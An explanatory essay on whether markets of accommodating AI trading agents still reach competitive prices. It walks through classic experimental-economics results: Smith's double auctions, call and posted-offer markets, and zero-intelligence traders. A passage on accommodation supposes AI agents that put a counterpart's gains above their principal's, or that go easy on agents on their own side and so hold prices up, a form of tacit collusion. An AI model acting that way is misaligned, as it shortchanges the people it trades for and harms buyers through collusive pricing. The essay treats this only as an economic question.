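# Will markets of accommodating AI buyers and sellers still find competitive prices?

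## What is a competitive price, and what makes a trader accommodating?

The competitive price of a good is the price at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers are willing to supply. Economists care about it because trade at that price puts the good in the hands of the people who value it most and draws it from the people who can supply it most cheaply. No trader can calculate this price, because the calculation needs everybody's private limits and each trader knows only their own. One old explanation for how traders still reach it is that each of them pursues their own gain. A rival explanation is that the rules of the market may sort good offers from bad ones, whatever the traders intend.

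*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) lists negotiating, setting prices and bidding among the tasks that large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) now perform. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week classified-ads market for the AI company's San Francisco staff, its model Claude represented both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026), 69 employees took part, each with 100 dollars to spend. Such an agent may give way more readily than its principal, the person it trades for, or hold out longer. It may also treat the other agents on its side of the market as colleagues. Whether prices would still be competitive depends on what makes them competitive in the first place.

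### A market of eight traders

Four buyers each want one unit of a good, which they value at $10, $8, $7 and $3. Four sellers each have one unit to sell, at costs of $2, $4, $5 and $9. A buyer's value is the most she will pay, and a seller's cost is the least he will accept. Economists call both reservation prices. No two traders have the same number, so we can call them buyer 10, seller 2 and so on.

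| Price | Buyers who want a unit | Sellers who will supply one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 3 (buyers 10, 8, 7) | 1 (seller 2) |
| 4.50 | 3 (buyers 10, 8, 7) | 2 (sellers 2, 4) |
| 5 to 7 | 3 (buyers 10, 8, 7) | 3 (sellers 2, 4, 5) |
| 7.50 | 2 (buyers 10, 8) | 3 (sellers 2, 4, 5) |
| 9.50 | 1 (buyer 10) | 4 (all) |

At a price of 4.50, three buyers want a unit but only two units are for sale. The buyer left without one would rather pay a little more than get nothing, so she raises her offer. At 5, seller 5 becomes willing to sell and the shortage ends. At 7.50, a seller is left with an unsold unit and has the same sort of reason to ask for less, until at 7 buyer 7 becomes willing to buy. At any price from 5 to 7, the number of units for sale can match the number wanted, and nobody has that reason to change their price. The competitive price here is therefore a range. It includes both ends because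 a trader at the edge, such as seller 5 at a price of 5, neither gains nor loses by trading. Where a calculation needs one number, the midpoint of 6 will do.

The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price doesn't affect the surplus, because anything extra the buyer pays goes to the seller. If the buyers with values 10, 8 and 7 trade with the sellers with costs 2, 4 and 5, the total surplus is 25 − 11 = 14, no matter who pairs with whom, and no other set of trades produces more. The buyer with value 3 and the seller with cost 9 are extra-marginal traders, meaning that the best outcome leaves them out.

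Traders whom the competitive price would exclude can still make deals. Suppose buyer 10 buys from seller 9 at 9.50. Both gain 50 cents, so the trade is reasonable for each of them. But seller 9 has displaced a seller with lower costs, and the total surplus from all trades can now be at most 10. More trades don't necessarily produce more surplus. If buyer 10 is paired with seller 9, buyer 8 with seller 5, buyer 7 with seller 4, and buyer 3 with seller 2, every pair can agree on a price that benefits both sides. All four units are sold, one more than in the best outcome, but the surplus is only 8.

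### Three outcomes that can come apart

Allocative efficiency is the surplus traders realise as a share of the largest surplus possible. Teaching software such as Vecon Lab's *Posted Offer Market* computes it by dividing everyone's total earnings by the maximum possible total. In the example, four trades worth 8 give an efficiency of 57%.

The usual measure of how close trade prices are to the competitive price is a coefficient called alpha. Struski and colleagues define it as 100 × σ₀ / P₀, where P₀ is the competitive price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of trade prices around P₀, rather than around their own average. For example, if the competitive price is 6 and every trade happens at 9, the prices have no spread, but alpha is 50.

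Two markets can both be perfectly efficient and trade at competitive prices, yet divide the surplus differently. If all three efficient trades take place at 5, buyers get 10 of the 14 in surplus and sellers get 4. At 7, which is also a competitive price, buyers get 4 and sellers get 10.

A market can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose buyer 10 pays 9 to seller 5, buyer 8 pays 6 to seller 4, and buyer 7 pays 3 to seller 2. Efficiency is 100%, and buyers and sellers each gain 7 as a group, exactly as they would at a uniform price of 6, the competitive midpoint. But alpha is about 41, and the individual gains are reversed. Buyer 10 earns 1 instead of 4, while buyer 7 earns 4 instead of 1. Now suppose instead that buyer 7 buys from seller 5 at 6 and nobody else trades. The only recorded price equals the competitive midpoint, but 86% of the possible surplus is lost.

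This second pattern also appears in experiments. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave language models a market of the same shape, with four buyers, four sellers and a competitive range of 65 to 70, and ran it under five sets of trading rules. One-to-one bargaining produced the prices closest to the competitive range but realised the least surplus, 56.4% of the maximum.

### How four sets of rules turn offers into trades

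In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post offers at any time while the market is open, and everyone can see the highest bid and the lowest ask. Suppose buyer 8 opens with a bid of 4 and seller 5 with an ask of 8. Seller 2 then asks 7, and buyer 7 bids 5. The gap between 5 and 7 is the spread. Buyer 10 can now bid 5.50 and hope a seller accepts, or she can take the ask of 7, which is called crossing the spread. If she takes it, she trades with seller 2 immediately at 7, and the two of them are done for the period while the others continue. Most large financial exchanges use some version of these rules, and Vernon Smith's human traders converged on the competitive price under them in his 1962 experiments.

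EconPort's *Double Auction Market*, an entry in a teaching handbook on experimental economics, notes that the double auction has no single standard form. In the version that Struski and colleagues programmed, the computer picks one trader at random for each turn and rejects any offer that doesn't improve on the current best. A buyer who bids more than the lowest ask pays only the ask.

A call market gathers all the offers before setting a price. The organiser sorts bids from the highest down and asks from the lowest up, which traces out demand and supply, as Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. The organiser then sets one price where the two cross. If everybody in the example states their true limit, the bids are 10, 8, 7 and 3 and the asks are 2, 4, 5 and 9. Sorting matches the three highest bids with the three lowest asks, and the fourth pair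 does not trade because the bid is below the ask. A common rule sets the price at the midpoint of the last matching pair, (7 + 5) / 2 = 6.

That last pair can gain by misstating their valuations, because their offers set the price. Buyer 7 can bid 5 instead of 7, which lowers the price to 5 and doubles her gain from 1 to 2. Seller 5 can likewise ask for 7. If both try it, the bid is below the ask, so they don't trade and 2 of the 14 in total gains is lost. Understating what one would pay, or overstating what one would accept, is called shading. Some of this loss is unavoidable in the smallest markets. As Aldridge recounts, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when one buyer and one seller each know only their own valuation, and the possible valuations overlap, no rules can secure every worthwhile trade while also keeping both sides willing to take part, giving neither a reason to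 misstate, and needing no outside subsidy.

Some trading rules can reduce that loss in larger markets. McAfee's 1992 design sets the price from the offers of the first pair that does not trade, here buyer 3 and seller 9, which gives (3 + 9) / 2 = 6. Buyer 7 cannot change that price by bidding less than her value, and if she bids below 6, she loses the trade. When the price is not between the offers of the last matching pair, the design cancels that pair's trade, which is the least valuable one.

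Posted-offer markets resemble shops. In the laboratory version that EconPort's *Posted Offer Market* (2006) describes, each seller privately chooses a price and a maximum quantity. Once all the prices are posted, buyers shop one at a time in random order and buy what they like. There is no haggling, so sellers can't correct a price until the next period. Suppose sellers 2, 4 and 5 post 6.50, 7.50 and 7.50. If buyer 7 shops first, she takes the cheap unit, buyers 10 and 8 pay 7.50 each, and the market realises the full surplus of 14. If buyer 10 shops first, she takes the cheap unit and buyer 7 can't afford the others. The surplus drops to 12, or to 11 if buyer 8 then picks seller 5 over seller 4. In the human experiments in *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions* (2010), prices tended to be higher and efficiency lower under posted offers than in a double auction,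 though the size of the effect varied with the design. In a posted-bid market, buyers post the prices and sellers choose among them.

The remaining institution, and the oldest, is bilateral bargaining, in which one buyer and one seller settle a price between themselves. *The Nature of Excess* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Price, 2010) notes that such markets "have existed for centuries". Chupilkin uses a minimal version in which the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, each side makes one proposal, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. A pair that could gain from trading may fail to agree, and the random pairing may match the wrong traders. In the eight-trader market, the second problem alone reduces the surplus. If the pairing is random and every pair that could gain from a deal makes one, the average surplus is 11 out of 14, or 79%. Goodwill within the pairs cannot recover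 the rest, because traders would need to be able to leave and find another partner.

How much a buyer loses by being generous also depends on the market's rules. Suppose buyer 10 offers her full 10. In the call market she pays 6, because other people's offers set the price. In the continuous double auction she pays 7 if an ask of 7 is standing. If no ask is standing, her bid stays publicly visible, and the first seller to notice it gets the full 10. In a posted-offer market, she can't make an offer.

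### Four meanings of "accommodating"

An accommodating trader gives up gains that it, or the person it acts for, could have kept. At least four kinds of behaviour fit this description, and they affect a market in different ways.

The mildest form of accommodation is conceding margin, which means accepting a worse price than one could have got while staying inside one's reservation price. If sellers 2, 4 and 5 concede everything and sell at cost, prices are 2, 4 and 5, alpha is 44, the sellers earn nothing, and efficiency is still 100%. By itself, a concession only moves money from one trader to the other, but its side effects can raise or lower efficiency. Conceding rescues deals that two stubborn traders would have lost, like the shaded trade between buyer 7 and seller 5. It can also let in traders who would not trade at the competitive price. Seller 9 makes a sale only if some buyer is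 willing to pay him 9 or more, and a buyer 10 who insists on something near the going price keeps him out.

An even more accommodating trader would go past her reservation price and trade at a loss. If a buyer who values a unit at 3 pays 6 to a seller whose cost is 5, she loses 3, he gains 1, and the market is worse off by 2. But some trades at a loss still benefit the market. If a buyer who values the unit at 7 pays 8 to the same seller, she loses 1, but the unit goes to someone who values it more than he does. Experimenters differ on whether to ban trades at a loss. Struski and colleagues let their agents lose money, whereas Chupilkin told his to stay within their reservation prices. The ban matters even for zero-intelligence traders, which are programs that bid at random.

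A trader may also give weight to the counterpart's gain. For example, a seller might maximise (p − c) + w(v − p), where p is the price, c is his cost, v is the buyer's value and w is the weight he puts on her gain. If w is zero, he is purely self-interested. If w is one fifth, a seller with a cost of 5 facing a buyer with a value of 10 would go as low as 3.75, where his loss of 1.25 equals a fifth of her gain of 6.25. His reason for accepting a loss matters, though an outsider would see only the loss. As long as w is below one on both sides and the two know each other's cost and value, they will never agree to a trade that destroys surplus, because neither values the other's gain enough to make up for their own loss. A trader who is merely careless about losses could agree to such a trade, and so could a kind one who has to guess how much the other party stands to gain.

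Traders who go easy on rivals are accommodating their own side of the market. Suppose sellers 2, 4 and 5 all ask 7.50 and none will undercut the others. Two units sell, say those of sellers 2 and 4. Compared with three trades at 6, the sellers' total gain rises from 7 to 9, the buyers' falls from 7 to 3, and 2 of surplus is lost. Seller 5 could sell his unsold unit to buyer 7 at 7 for a gain of 2, but his restraint keeps the price up. Traders on one side collude when they hold prices away from the competitive level at the other side's expense, even if they have made no agreement. An accommodating seller can lower prices by conceding to buyers or keep them high by going easy on other sellers, so knowing only that an agent is agreeable tells us very little about the prices it will produce.

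### Self-interest without hard bargaining, and the reverse

A self-interested trader need not drive a hard bargain, because self-interest concerns whose gains she cares about rather than how she behaves. Take buyer 10 again, with an ask of 7 in front of her and just enough time for one more move. Accepting gives her 3 for certain. Bidding 5.50 would give her 4.50 if a seller took it and nothing otherwise. If she cares only about her own expected earnings, she should bid if she thinks the chance of a sale is above two thirds and accept the ask if she thinks it is lower. An observer who saw her accept would learn about her estimate of the odds but nothing about her character.

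Theory does not always require haggling either. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) studies repeated double auctions among traders who bid their true indifference prices, the prices at which they would as soon trade as not. These traders refuse any worse price but don't try to get a better one. Under general conditions, any prices and allocations that the process keeps returning to form a competitive equilibrium with transfers, which is the equilibrium that would follow if some wealth had first moved between traders. The proof does not cover traders who shade their bids, as real traders often do.

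In *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910), the English economist Philip Wicksteed observed that a housewife at a market stall has her family's wants in mind, just as she does when she serves the potatoes at home. Her purchase is a business matter only because she is not buying for the stallkeeper's benefit. The economic relation does not exclude everyone except me, he wrote; "it potentially includes every one but you". He called this feature "non-tuism", from the Latin *tu*, "you". A trader may act for herself, her children or a foreign mission, as long as she is not acting for the person she is trading with.

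Wicksteed's best example of hard bargaining from an unselfish motive is the trustee. People who manage an estate in which they have no personal stake often bargain harder for it than they would for themselves, because they may be generous with their own money but not with a ward's. An AI agent that is loyal to its principal is in much the same position. It doesn't need to want money to bargain hard, but it does need to count its principal's gains and leave out the counterpart's.

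An agent may not do so, however. Wicksteed noted that administrators of a charity disagree about whether to go easy on the people they do business with. Some feel that a charitable body should not drive a hard bargain, and others that leniency comes close to defrauding the fund. An AI agent trained to help whoever is talking to it could face that question in every negotiation, since the counterpart is talking to it too. Human markets were never purely non-tuist either. Wicksteed thought the economic relation seldom stays isolated for long, as when shoppers favour stallkeepers they like or doctors come to care about their patients. Human traders who reach good prices may well do so while caring somewhat about each other.

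*Price Formation in Double Auctions* (Gjerstad and Dickhaut, 1995) describes a market in two steps. Traders' behaviour turns their values, costs and experience into offers, and the institution then turns those offers into trades. This lets us ask which behaviour traders must supply themselves for prices to be competitive, and which the rules can replace. A rule can forbid losses, and a call market can do the sorting that hard-nosed buyers do elsewhere. It is much less clear what rule would make seller 5 undercut two rivals he prefers to leave alone.

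## How do human traders reach the competitive price, and when do they fail?

Edward Chamberlin was the first economist to test whether real people reach the competitive price. "An Experimental Imperfect Market" (1948) describes a market he ran in his classroom. Each student held a card with a private value or cost, walked around the room, and haggled with one person at a time until they struck a deal or time ran out. Prices did not settle at the competitive level. Chamberlin suspected that economists had unconsciously assumed the traders in their theories knew the equilibrium, when only economists know it.

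Vernon Smith had been a subject in Chamberlin's experiment, and in 1955 he began running his own. He kept the private cards but changed how people traded. Chamberlin's students addressed one person at a time, whereas Smith's called out each bid or ask to the whole room, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Chamberlin ran a single trading period, but Smith closed the market after five to ten minutes and reopened it with the same cards so that people could use what they had just seen. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Smith wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some learning of this kind.

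In *Endogenizing market institutions* (Kirchsteiger, Niederle and Potters, 2004), each trader chose who would hear an offer. This design includes Chamberlin's and Smith's markets as special cases, along with markets between those two extremes.

### Smith's first market

Smith's first market had eleven buyers with values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers with the same range of costs. The competitive price was $2.00, at which six units could be traded, but none of the traders knew this. Struski and colleagues later gave the same market to language models.

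| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average price | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Alpha | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Alpha fell by more than two thirds in five periods. Every price was between $1.70 and $2.25, although the cards allowed trades from $0.75 to $3.25.

Efficiency did not necessarily improve as prices converged. The sixth pair of traders, with a value and a cost of exactly $2.00, adds nothing to the surplus, so the five trades of the first period could have realised the full $7.50 even though prices were at their most dispersed. In the fourth period prices were much closer to $2.00, but one extra-marginal buyer and one extra-marginal seller traded. At the prices Smith recorded, they can only have been the buyer with a value of $1.75 and the seller with a cost of $2.25. Their trades reduced the surplus by 50 cents,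 or 7%.

The first period favored buyers instead. If the five strongest traders on each side all traded at the average price of $1.80, buyers gained $4.75 and sellers gained $2.75. At $2.00, each side would have gained $3.75.

### How the price gets there

In Smith's example of how a trading period opens, a buyer who values the good at $2.50 shouts "Buy at $1.00", and a seller whose cost is $1.50 asks for $3.60. Both would gain from a deal at $2.00, but neither has a reason to offer that price until rivals make better offers. Once another seller asks for $3.00, nobody will pay $3.60, and buyers outbid each other in the same way. Sellers with high costs and buyers with low values have to drop out first, so the traders still competing when the gap between bids and asks gets narrow are mostly the ones who should trade. Sellers in Chamberlin's room couldn't compete this way when they hadn't heard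 their rivals' offers.

Traders can reach the competitive price without moderating their offers. Smith tape-recorded every bid and ask in his tenth market and found that the scatter of offers changed little after about the eighth trade. Traders kept trying high asks and low bids until the end of the last period, even as the prices of completed trades continued to converge.

The next push on the price comes from traders who can't find a trade, as in the eight-trader market. At $1.80, the average price in the first period of Smith's first market, one willing buyer goes without a unit, and at $2.30 three willing sellers have no buyer.

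Traders who make a deal also learn from it. In Smith's seventh market, the competitive price was $3.40, but several sellers had very low costs, and one of them opened by selling at 50 cents. These sellers made what must have seemed a good profit, then saw later sellers get far more and bargained harder in the following periods. The average price rose from $2.12 to $3.34 over six periods, and alpha fell from 49.1 to 2.7. In Gjerstad and Dickhaut's formal model of this sort of learning, traders use past bids, asks and trades to judge how likely an offer is to be accepted.

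Under the traditional rule, named after Léon Walras, the price moves faster when the gap between the number of units offered and the number wanted is larger. Smith's data better fitted a rule in which the price moves faster when what he called excess rent is larger. Excess rent is the total that all willing buyers and sellers would gain if they could all trade at the current price, minus the surplus at the competitive price. In the eight-trader market, raising the price from 7.50 to 8.50 doubles the number of unsold units from one to two but quadruples the excess rent from 0.50 to 2.

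Smith reasoned that traders compare the latest price with their own limit and resist more when they stand to gain less, so those with the most surplus give way first. Later experiments broadly support the Walrasian rule, but it is still an open question which rule is right.

### The same result in 104 markets

*Competitive Market Behavior* (Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with more than 1,700 people in 104 markets, and prices converged after a handful of periods. *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (Asikis and Nax, 2026), which reuses the data, explains that each person could trade one unit per round, usually for ten rounds. Buyers could not bid above their values, and sellers could not ask for less than their costs. Participants did not know how many others were in the market or what their limits were.

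The experimenters also varied what traders could see. Some saw every offer and price, and others saw only one side's offers. *Feedback effects in the experimental double auction with private information* (Ikica, 2019) describes a "black box" version, in which people saw nobody else's offers and learned a price only by trading at it. Smith had concluded that convergence depended on "absolute publicity of all bids, offers, and transactions". That condition looks stricter than necessary, since the 104 markets include black boxes, though the largest group, 29 small markets, did show traders everything.

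Early prices were typically below the competitive level, as in Smith's first market. Part of the reason seems to be that buyers bargained more aggressively than sellers at the start, a pattern Ikica and colleagues found in the 80,000 bids and asks they analysed. The bias is regular enough that Asikis and Nax correct for it when they estimate the competitive price from the latest trade. They multiply that trade's price by a factor that depends on the round and the number of deals already made.

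The more patient side of a market can keep an advantage even when prices look stable. In *The Competitive Market Paradox*, Gjerstad (2006) mixed people with automated traders and varied how quickly the automated traders made bids and asks. The side that conceded more slowly moved the price in its favour. One side often did much better than the other, even though prices varied little and efficiency was close to the maximum. A small alpha is therefore weak evidence that neither side is being too generous.

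Theory has lagged behind the laboratory experiments. Asikis and Nax turned to machine learning partly because nobody has worked out what behaviour is strategically optimal in a continuous double auction. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* presents its proof as the first theoretical explanation of the laboratory results, but the proof does not guarantee that prices settle down, as they generally do in the laboratory.

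### Few traders, full information and market power

A market can reach the competitive price with only a few traders. Martinelli, Wang and Zheng (2022), in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, study a call market in which traders pay or receive what they offered. They look for Nash equilibria, in which no trader could do better by changing only their own offer. They prove that every such equilibrium with some trade is competitive if and only if at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price.

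They then put two buyers and two sellers in a laboratory, under Smith's double-auction rules and under the call-market rules. Prices were mostly in the competitive range under both, although people knew only their own limits. When only one seller was willing to trade at every competitive price, the double auction produced higher prices, fewer trades and less surplus. In the call market, the same monopoly reduced trade, but prices still drifted towards the competitive level. Martinelli and co-authors suggest that the monopolist may have learned too little about the buyers to exploit them.

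Kimbrough and Smyth (2018), in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, chose a market in which the competitive price is about as unfair as it can be. Every buyer valued each unit at $17.70, and each unit cost every seller $15.40. If buyers want more units than sellers have, competition drives the price up to $17.70 and sellers get the entire surplus. If sellers have more units than buyers want, the price falls to $15.40 and buyers get it all. At either price, the losing side earned only the 25-cent commission that both sides received on each trade.

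Earlier markets of this shape had converged when traders knew only their own limits, but they converged much less reliably in four sessions where Smith told all the traders each other's limits. Smith thought sellers held out for more when they could see how badly they were doing. Buyers might have given way because they wanted an equal split or were afraid of missing a deal.

Kimbrough and Smyth gave four buyers and four sellers full information and varied the size of the shortage or glut. The table shows results from the fifth and final period.

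| Market | Competitive price | Average price | Share of efficient trades made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of 5 units | 17.70 | 17.76 | 95% |
| Shortage of 1 unit | 17.70 | 16.80 | 88% |
| Glut of 5 units | 15.40 | 15.44 | 98% |
| Glut of 1 unit | 15.40 | 15.61 | 95% |

With a gap of five units, prices reached the competitive level even though one side knew it would get almost nothing. People who cared about fairness either gave up on it or couldn't enforce it. (The average of 17.76 includes two trades, at $19 and $20, on which the buyers lost money.) With a gap of one unit, prices did not reach the competitive level, and they were furthest from it when buyers benefited from the difference.

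Kimbrough and Smyth attribute the failure to market power, here meaning one trader's ability to move the price by holding back. In the shortage of one unit, four buyers want four units each and the sellers have fifteen. If one buyer stops at two units, total demand falls to fourteen and the competitive price drops to $15.40. She then earns $5.10 ($2.55 on each of two units) instead of $1 (25 cents on each of four). In the shortage of five, the sellers have only eleven units. Even if she bought nothing, the other three buyers would still want twelve, so holding back would not lower the competitive price.

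Prices also failed to converge when Kimbrough and Smyth made the limits private again but kept the shortage of one unit, so knowing each other's limits was not the cause. But they found little sign that individual traders were deliberately holding units back. Part of the result may be because a gap of one unit leaves fewer disappointed traders to push the price toward the competitive level. Four sessions of each kind are too few to tell how much this mattered.

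### Other ways a double auction can fail

In Smith's eighth market, only sellers could call out prices, as in most shops, and he expected prices to stay high. In the first period, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, above the competitive price of $2.25. After seeing later buyers pay as little as $2.00, they refused high asks. Average prices stayed below $2.25 for the next three periods, while alpha rose from 2.9 to 7.0. When Smith let buyers call out bids as well, prices moved back towards the competitive level.

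Smith's sellers, unlike those in the posted-offer experiments, could cut their prices in the middle of a period. That may explain why his result seems to conflict with those experiments, in which prices tended to be higher than in a double auction. The difference suggests that sellers' ability to undercut each other matters more to buyers than the right to make bids, although Smith's evidence here comes from a single group of students.

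Costs that sellers must pay in advance cause a different problem. In most of these experiments, a seller bears his cost only if he sells. Smith ran one pilot market in which sellers decided at the start of each period whether to produce, and lost the full cost if they found no buyer. Prices began below the competitive level of $4.50, as one would expect from sellers who had already committed to their costs, and approached it more slowly than in his other markets. By the last two periods, a seller with a cost of $4.25 had stopped producing, though he could have profited at the competitive price.

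The goods in these experiments also disappear at the end of each period. When people can keep an asset and resell it later, double auctions are prone to bubbles and crashes. In *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets*, Guler, Lugovskyy and colleagues (2024) found significantly smaller bubbles with two sets of rules under which all trades happen at one price.

### Were the rules or the motives responsible?

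In Smith's fourth market, every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was also the competitive price, so selling at that price would have earned them nothing. The average price stopped falling at about $3.30. Even a cut in demand didn't bring it down, because the sellers, as Smith put it, "presented a solid front". Nine of the ten efficient trades still took place, so the sellers' resistance mainly affected how the gains were split between buyers and sellers.

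These students were trading for imaginary profits. Smith later ran the same design with real money, paying traders their profits plus 5 cents for each deal, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. Both markets had the same trading rules, but the traders had different reasons for accepting a low price. This is only one comparison between two groups of people, and the extra 5 cents made selling at cost profitable, but it shows that good rules alone don't guarantee a competitive price.

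Smith told the buyers in his experiments that lower prices were better, and told both sides never to trade at a loss. Later experimenters paid cash instead of imaginary profits. Their subjects therefore had a reason to want gains, and traded under rules that rewarded good offers. An experimenter can change the payments, the information or the number of units, but can't set how much one trader cares about another. *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions* (2008) addresses this limitation by replacing the people with programs whose behaviour the researchers can choose.

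## How much can the rules achieve when traders bid at random?

In "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962), the economist Gary Becker asked how much of ordinary market behaviour would survive if buyers were irrational. Suppose each household has $100 and picks at random among all the ways of splitting it between bread and everything else. If a loaf costs $1, a household can buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and the average over many households is 50. If the price rises to $2, nobody can afford more than 50 loaves, and the average falls to 25. Some households will happen to buy more bread than before, but total demand still falls as the price rises, because the higher price puts the largest purchases out of reach. Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", a line quoted by Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price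 formation?*

Shyam Sunder points out in *The importance of structural rationality* that Becker assumed the textbook story, in which prices adjust until demand equals supply. Becker therefore did not explain where the price comes from. Real markets have no separate stage for this adjustment, and traders in Smith's double auctions struck deals before prices had reached that point. Becker's work left open whether random behaviour could also produce good outcomes in such markets, and Sunder came across the answer largely by accident.

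### A trading strategy in one line of code

After the press blamed the 1987 stock market crash on program trading, Sunder set up a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by keyboard in a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. The competitive price was between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs' prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and also moved to the competitive level, but stayed more volatile.

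The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher, so Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote one. Each seller asked for a random price between his cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and her value. The program had no memory and did not try to make money. When twelve copies traded with each other, prices varied more than in the other two markets but still came close to the competitive level. Efficiency was about 99%, almost the same as for the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug, and none of the many they found changed the result.

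Gode and Sunder published the finding in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, could each trade one or more units, one at a time and in a fixed order. A trade took place when a bid met or exceeded an ask. The earlier of the two offers set the price, and the trade cancelled all other standing offers. Trading periods lasted four minutes for the business students and thirty seconds for the programs. In the programs' periods, the computer repeatedly picked a trader at random to make an offer.

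Gode and Sunder tested two kinds of zero-intelligence trader. The unconstrained kind, ZI-U, picked any whole-number price from 1 to 200 with equal probability, even if the trade would lose money. The constrained kind, ZI-C, picked in the same way but only from prices that would not cause it a loss. Comparing ZI-U with ZI-C traders shows the effect of banning losses, and comparing ZI-C traders with people shows what motives and intelligence add.

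The table gives average efficiency (in percent) in five markets with different values and costs, as reproduced in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009).

| Market | ZI-U programs | ZI-C programs | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Second | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Third | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Fifth | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

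The ZI-C programs slightly outperformed the students in the first two markets and beat them by seven points in the fifth.

Unconstrained (ZI-U) traders will agree to anything sooner or later, so given enough time every unit changes hands, including those of extra-marginal traders. In the eight-trader market, that means four trades and an efficiency of only 57%. Efficiency depends on how much surplus the extra-marginal trades destroy, which is probably why the ZI-U figures vary so widely. In the first two markets, even these traders realised 90% of the surplus, so the ban on losses could add little. The ban's most impressive result was in the fourth market, where it raised efficiency from 48.8% to 98.2%.

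### Prices narrow within a period, then scatter again

ZI-U prices showed no pattern and did not approach any particular level. Human prices settled near the competitive price after early adjustment. ZI-C prices were more volatile than human prices and did not improve from one period to the next, because the programs had no memory. Within each period, however, ZI-C prices drifted towards the competitive level. Tubaro reports that their deviation from it shrank significantly as the number of trades increased.

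The eight-trader market shows why this happens. At the start, traders who refuse losses can agree on any price from 2 to 10. If buyer 10 and seller 2 trade first and leave, the remaining traders can only agree on prices from 4 to 8. If buyer 8 and seller 4 trade next, the range narrows to 5 to 7, which is the competitive range. Random traders don't always leave in that order, but buyers with high values tend to make high bids and sellers with low costs tend to make low asks, so they often trade early. When the next period starts, everyone returns and the range is 2 to 10 again.

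Researchers disagree about whether this counts as convergence. Cliff (2021) describes the market dynamics as surprisingly human-like in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, but Gjerstad and Shachat deny that the prices converge in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006) ran ZI-C traders for ten trading days and measured an efficiency of 95.7% and an alpha of 15.6. In the same market, programs that used Gjerstad and Dickhaut's learning model reached an efficiency of 99.2% and an alpha of 4.2. The random traders' prices were somewhat more scattered than those of Smith's students in the opening period of his first market, when alpha was 11.8.

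Changing the pricing rule can reduce this scatter. Niu and colleagues first set each price halfway between the matched bid and ask. When they instead used the average of the last four matched pairs, alpha fell from 15.6 to 12.2. Efficiency did not change, because the new rule affected what traders paid but not who traded.

Random offers also leave individual gains largely to luck. Gode and Sunder measured profit dispersion, or how far traders' profits typically differ from what they would earn at the competitive price. It was significantly higher among ZI-U traders than in the other two groups. It tended to fall slightly over successive periods among people, but not among the programs. Ladley notes that memory or strategy must therefore explain the human improvement.

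### Why random offers select the right traders

Suppose each buyer in the eight-trader market bids at random between 0 and her value, and each seller asks for a random price between his cost and 12. A computer repeatedly draws one buyer and one seller. Each makes a new offer, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

Buyer 10 and seller 2 can trade only if her bid is above 2 and his ask is below 10. Each happens 80% of the time. When both happen, the bid and the ask are spread evenly between 2 and 10, so the bid exceeds the ask half the time. The chance of a trade is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32%.

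Buyer 3 and seller 2 can trade only if her bid is above 2 and his ask is below 3. Her bid is high enough one time in three, and his ask is low enough one time in ten. When both happen, the bid is again higher than the ask half the time. The chance of a trade is therefore 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/2, or about 1.7%. In general, a buyer with value v and a seller with a lower cost c trade with probability (v − c)² / [2v(M − c)], where M is the highest permitted ask and is at least v. The table applies this formula to every pair.

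| | Seller 2 | Seller 4 | Seller 5 | Seller 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 10 | 32% | 22.5% | 17.9% | 1.7% |
| Buyer 8 | 22.5% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 0 |
| Buyer 7 | 17.9% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Buyer 3 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buyer 3 rarely trades, although nobody is trying to keep her out. Both sides ask for a random margin, and a surplus of only 1 leaves little room for two margins. Buyer 10 is about nineteen times as likely as buyer 3 to reach a deal with seller 2. That ratio is the same whether the highest permitted ask is 20 or 200, although trades take longer when the limit is higher.

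Eleven of the sixteen pairs could gain from trading, and two of those eleven include an extra-marginal trader. If the computer picked one of the eleven at random and made them trade, the trade would include an extra-marginal trader 18% of the time. With random offers, the first trade includes one only about 2% of the time. The risk grows later in the period, because buyer 3 has fewer rivals for seller 2 once other buyers have left. Even so, if the computer keeps drawing pairs until no worthwhile trade remains, the average surplus is about 13.7 out of 14, or 98%. When the same traders each had one randomly chosen partner and accepted any deal that benefited both, the average was 79%.

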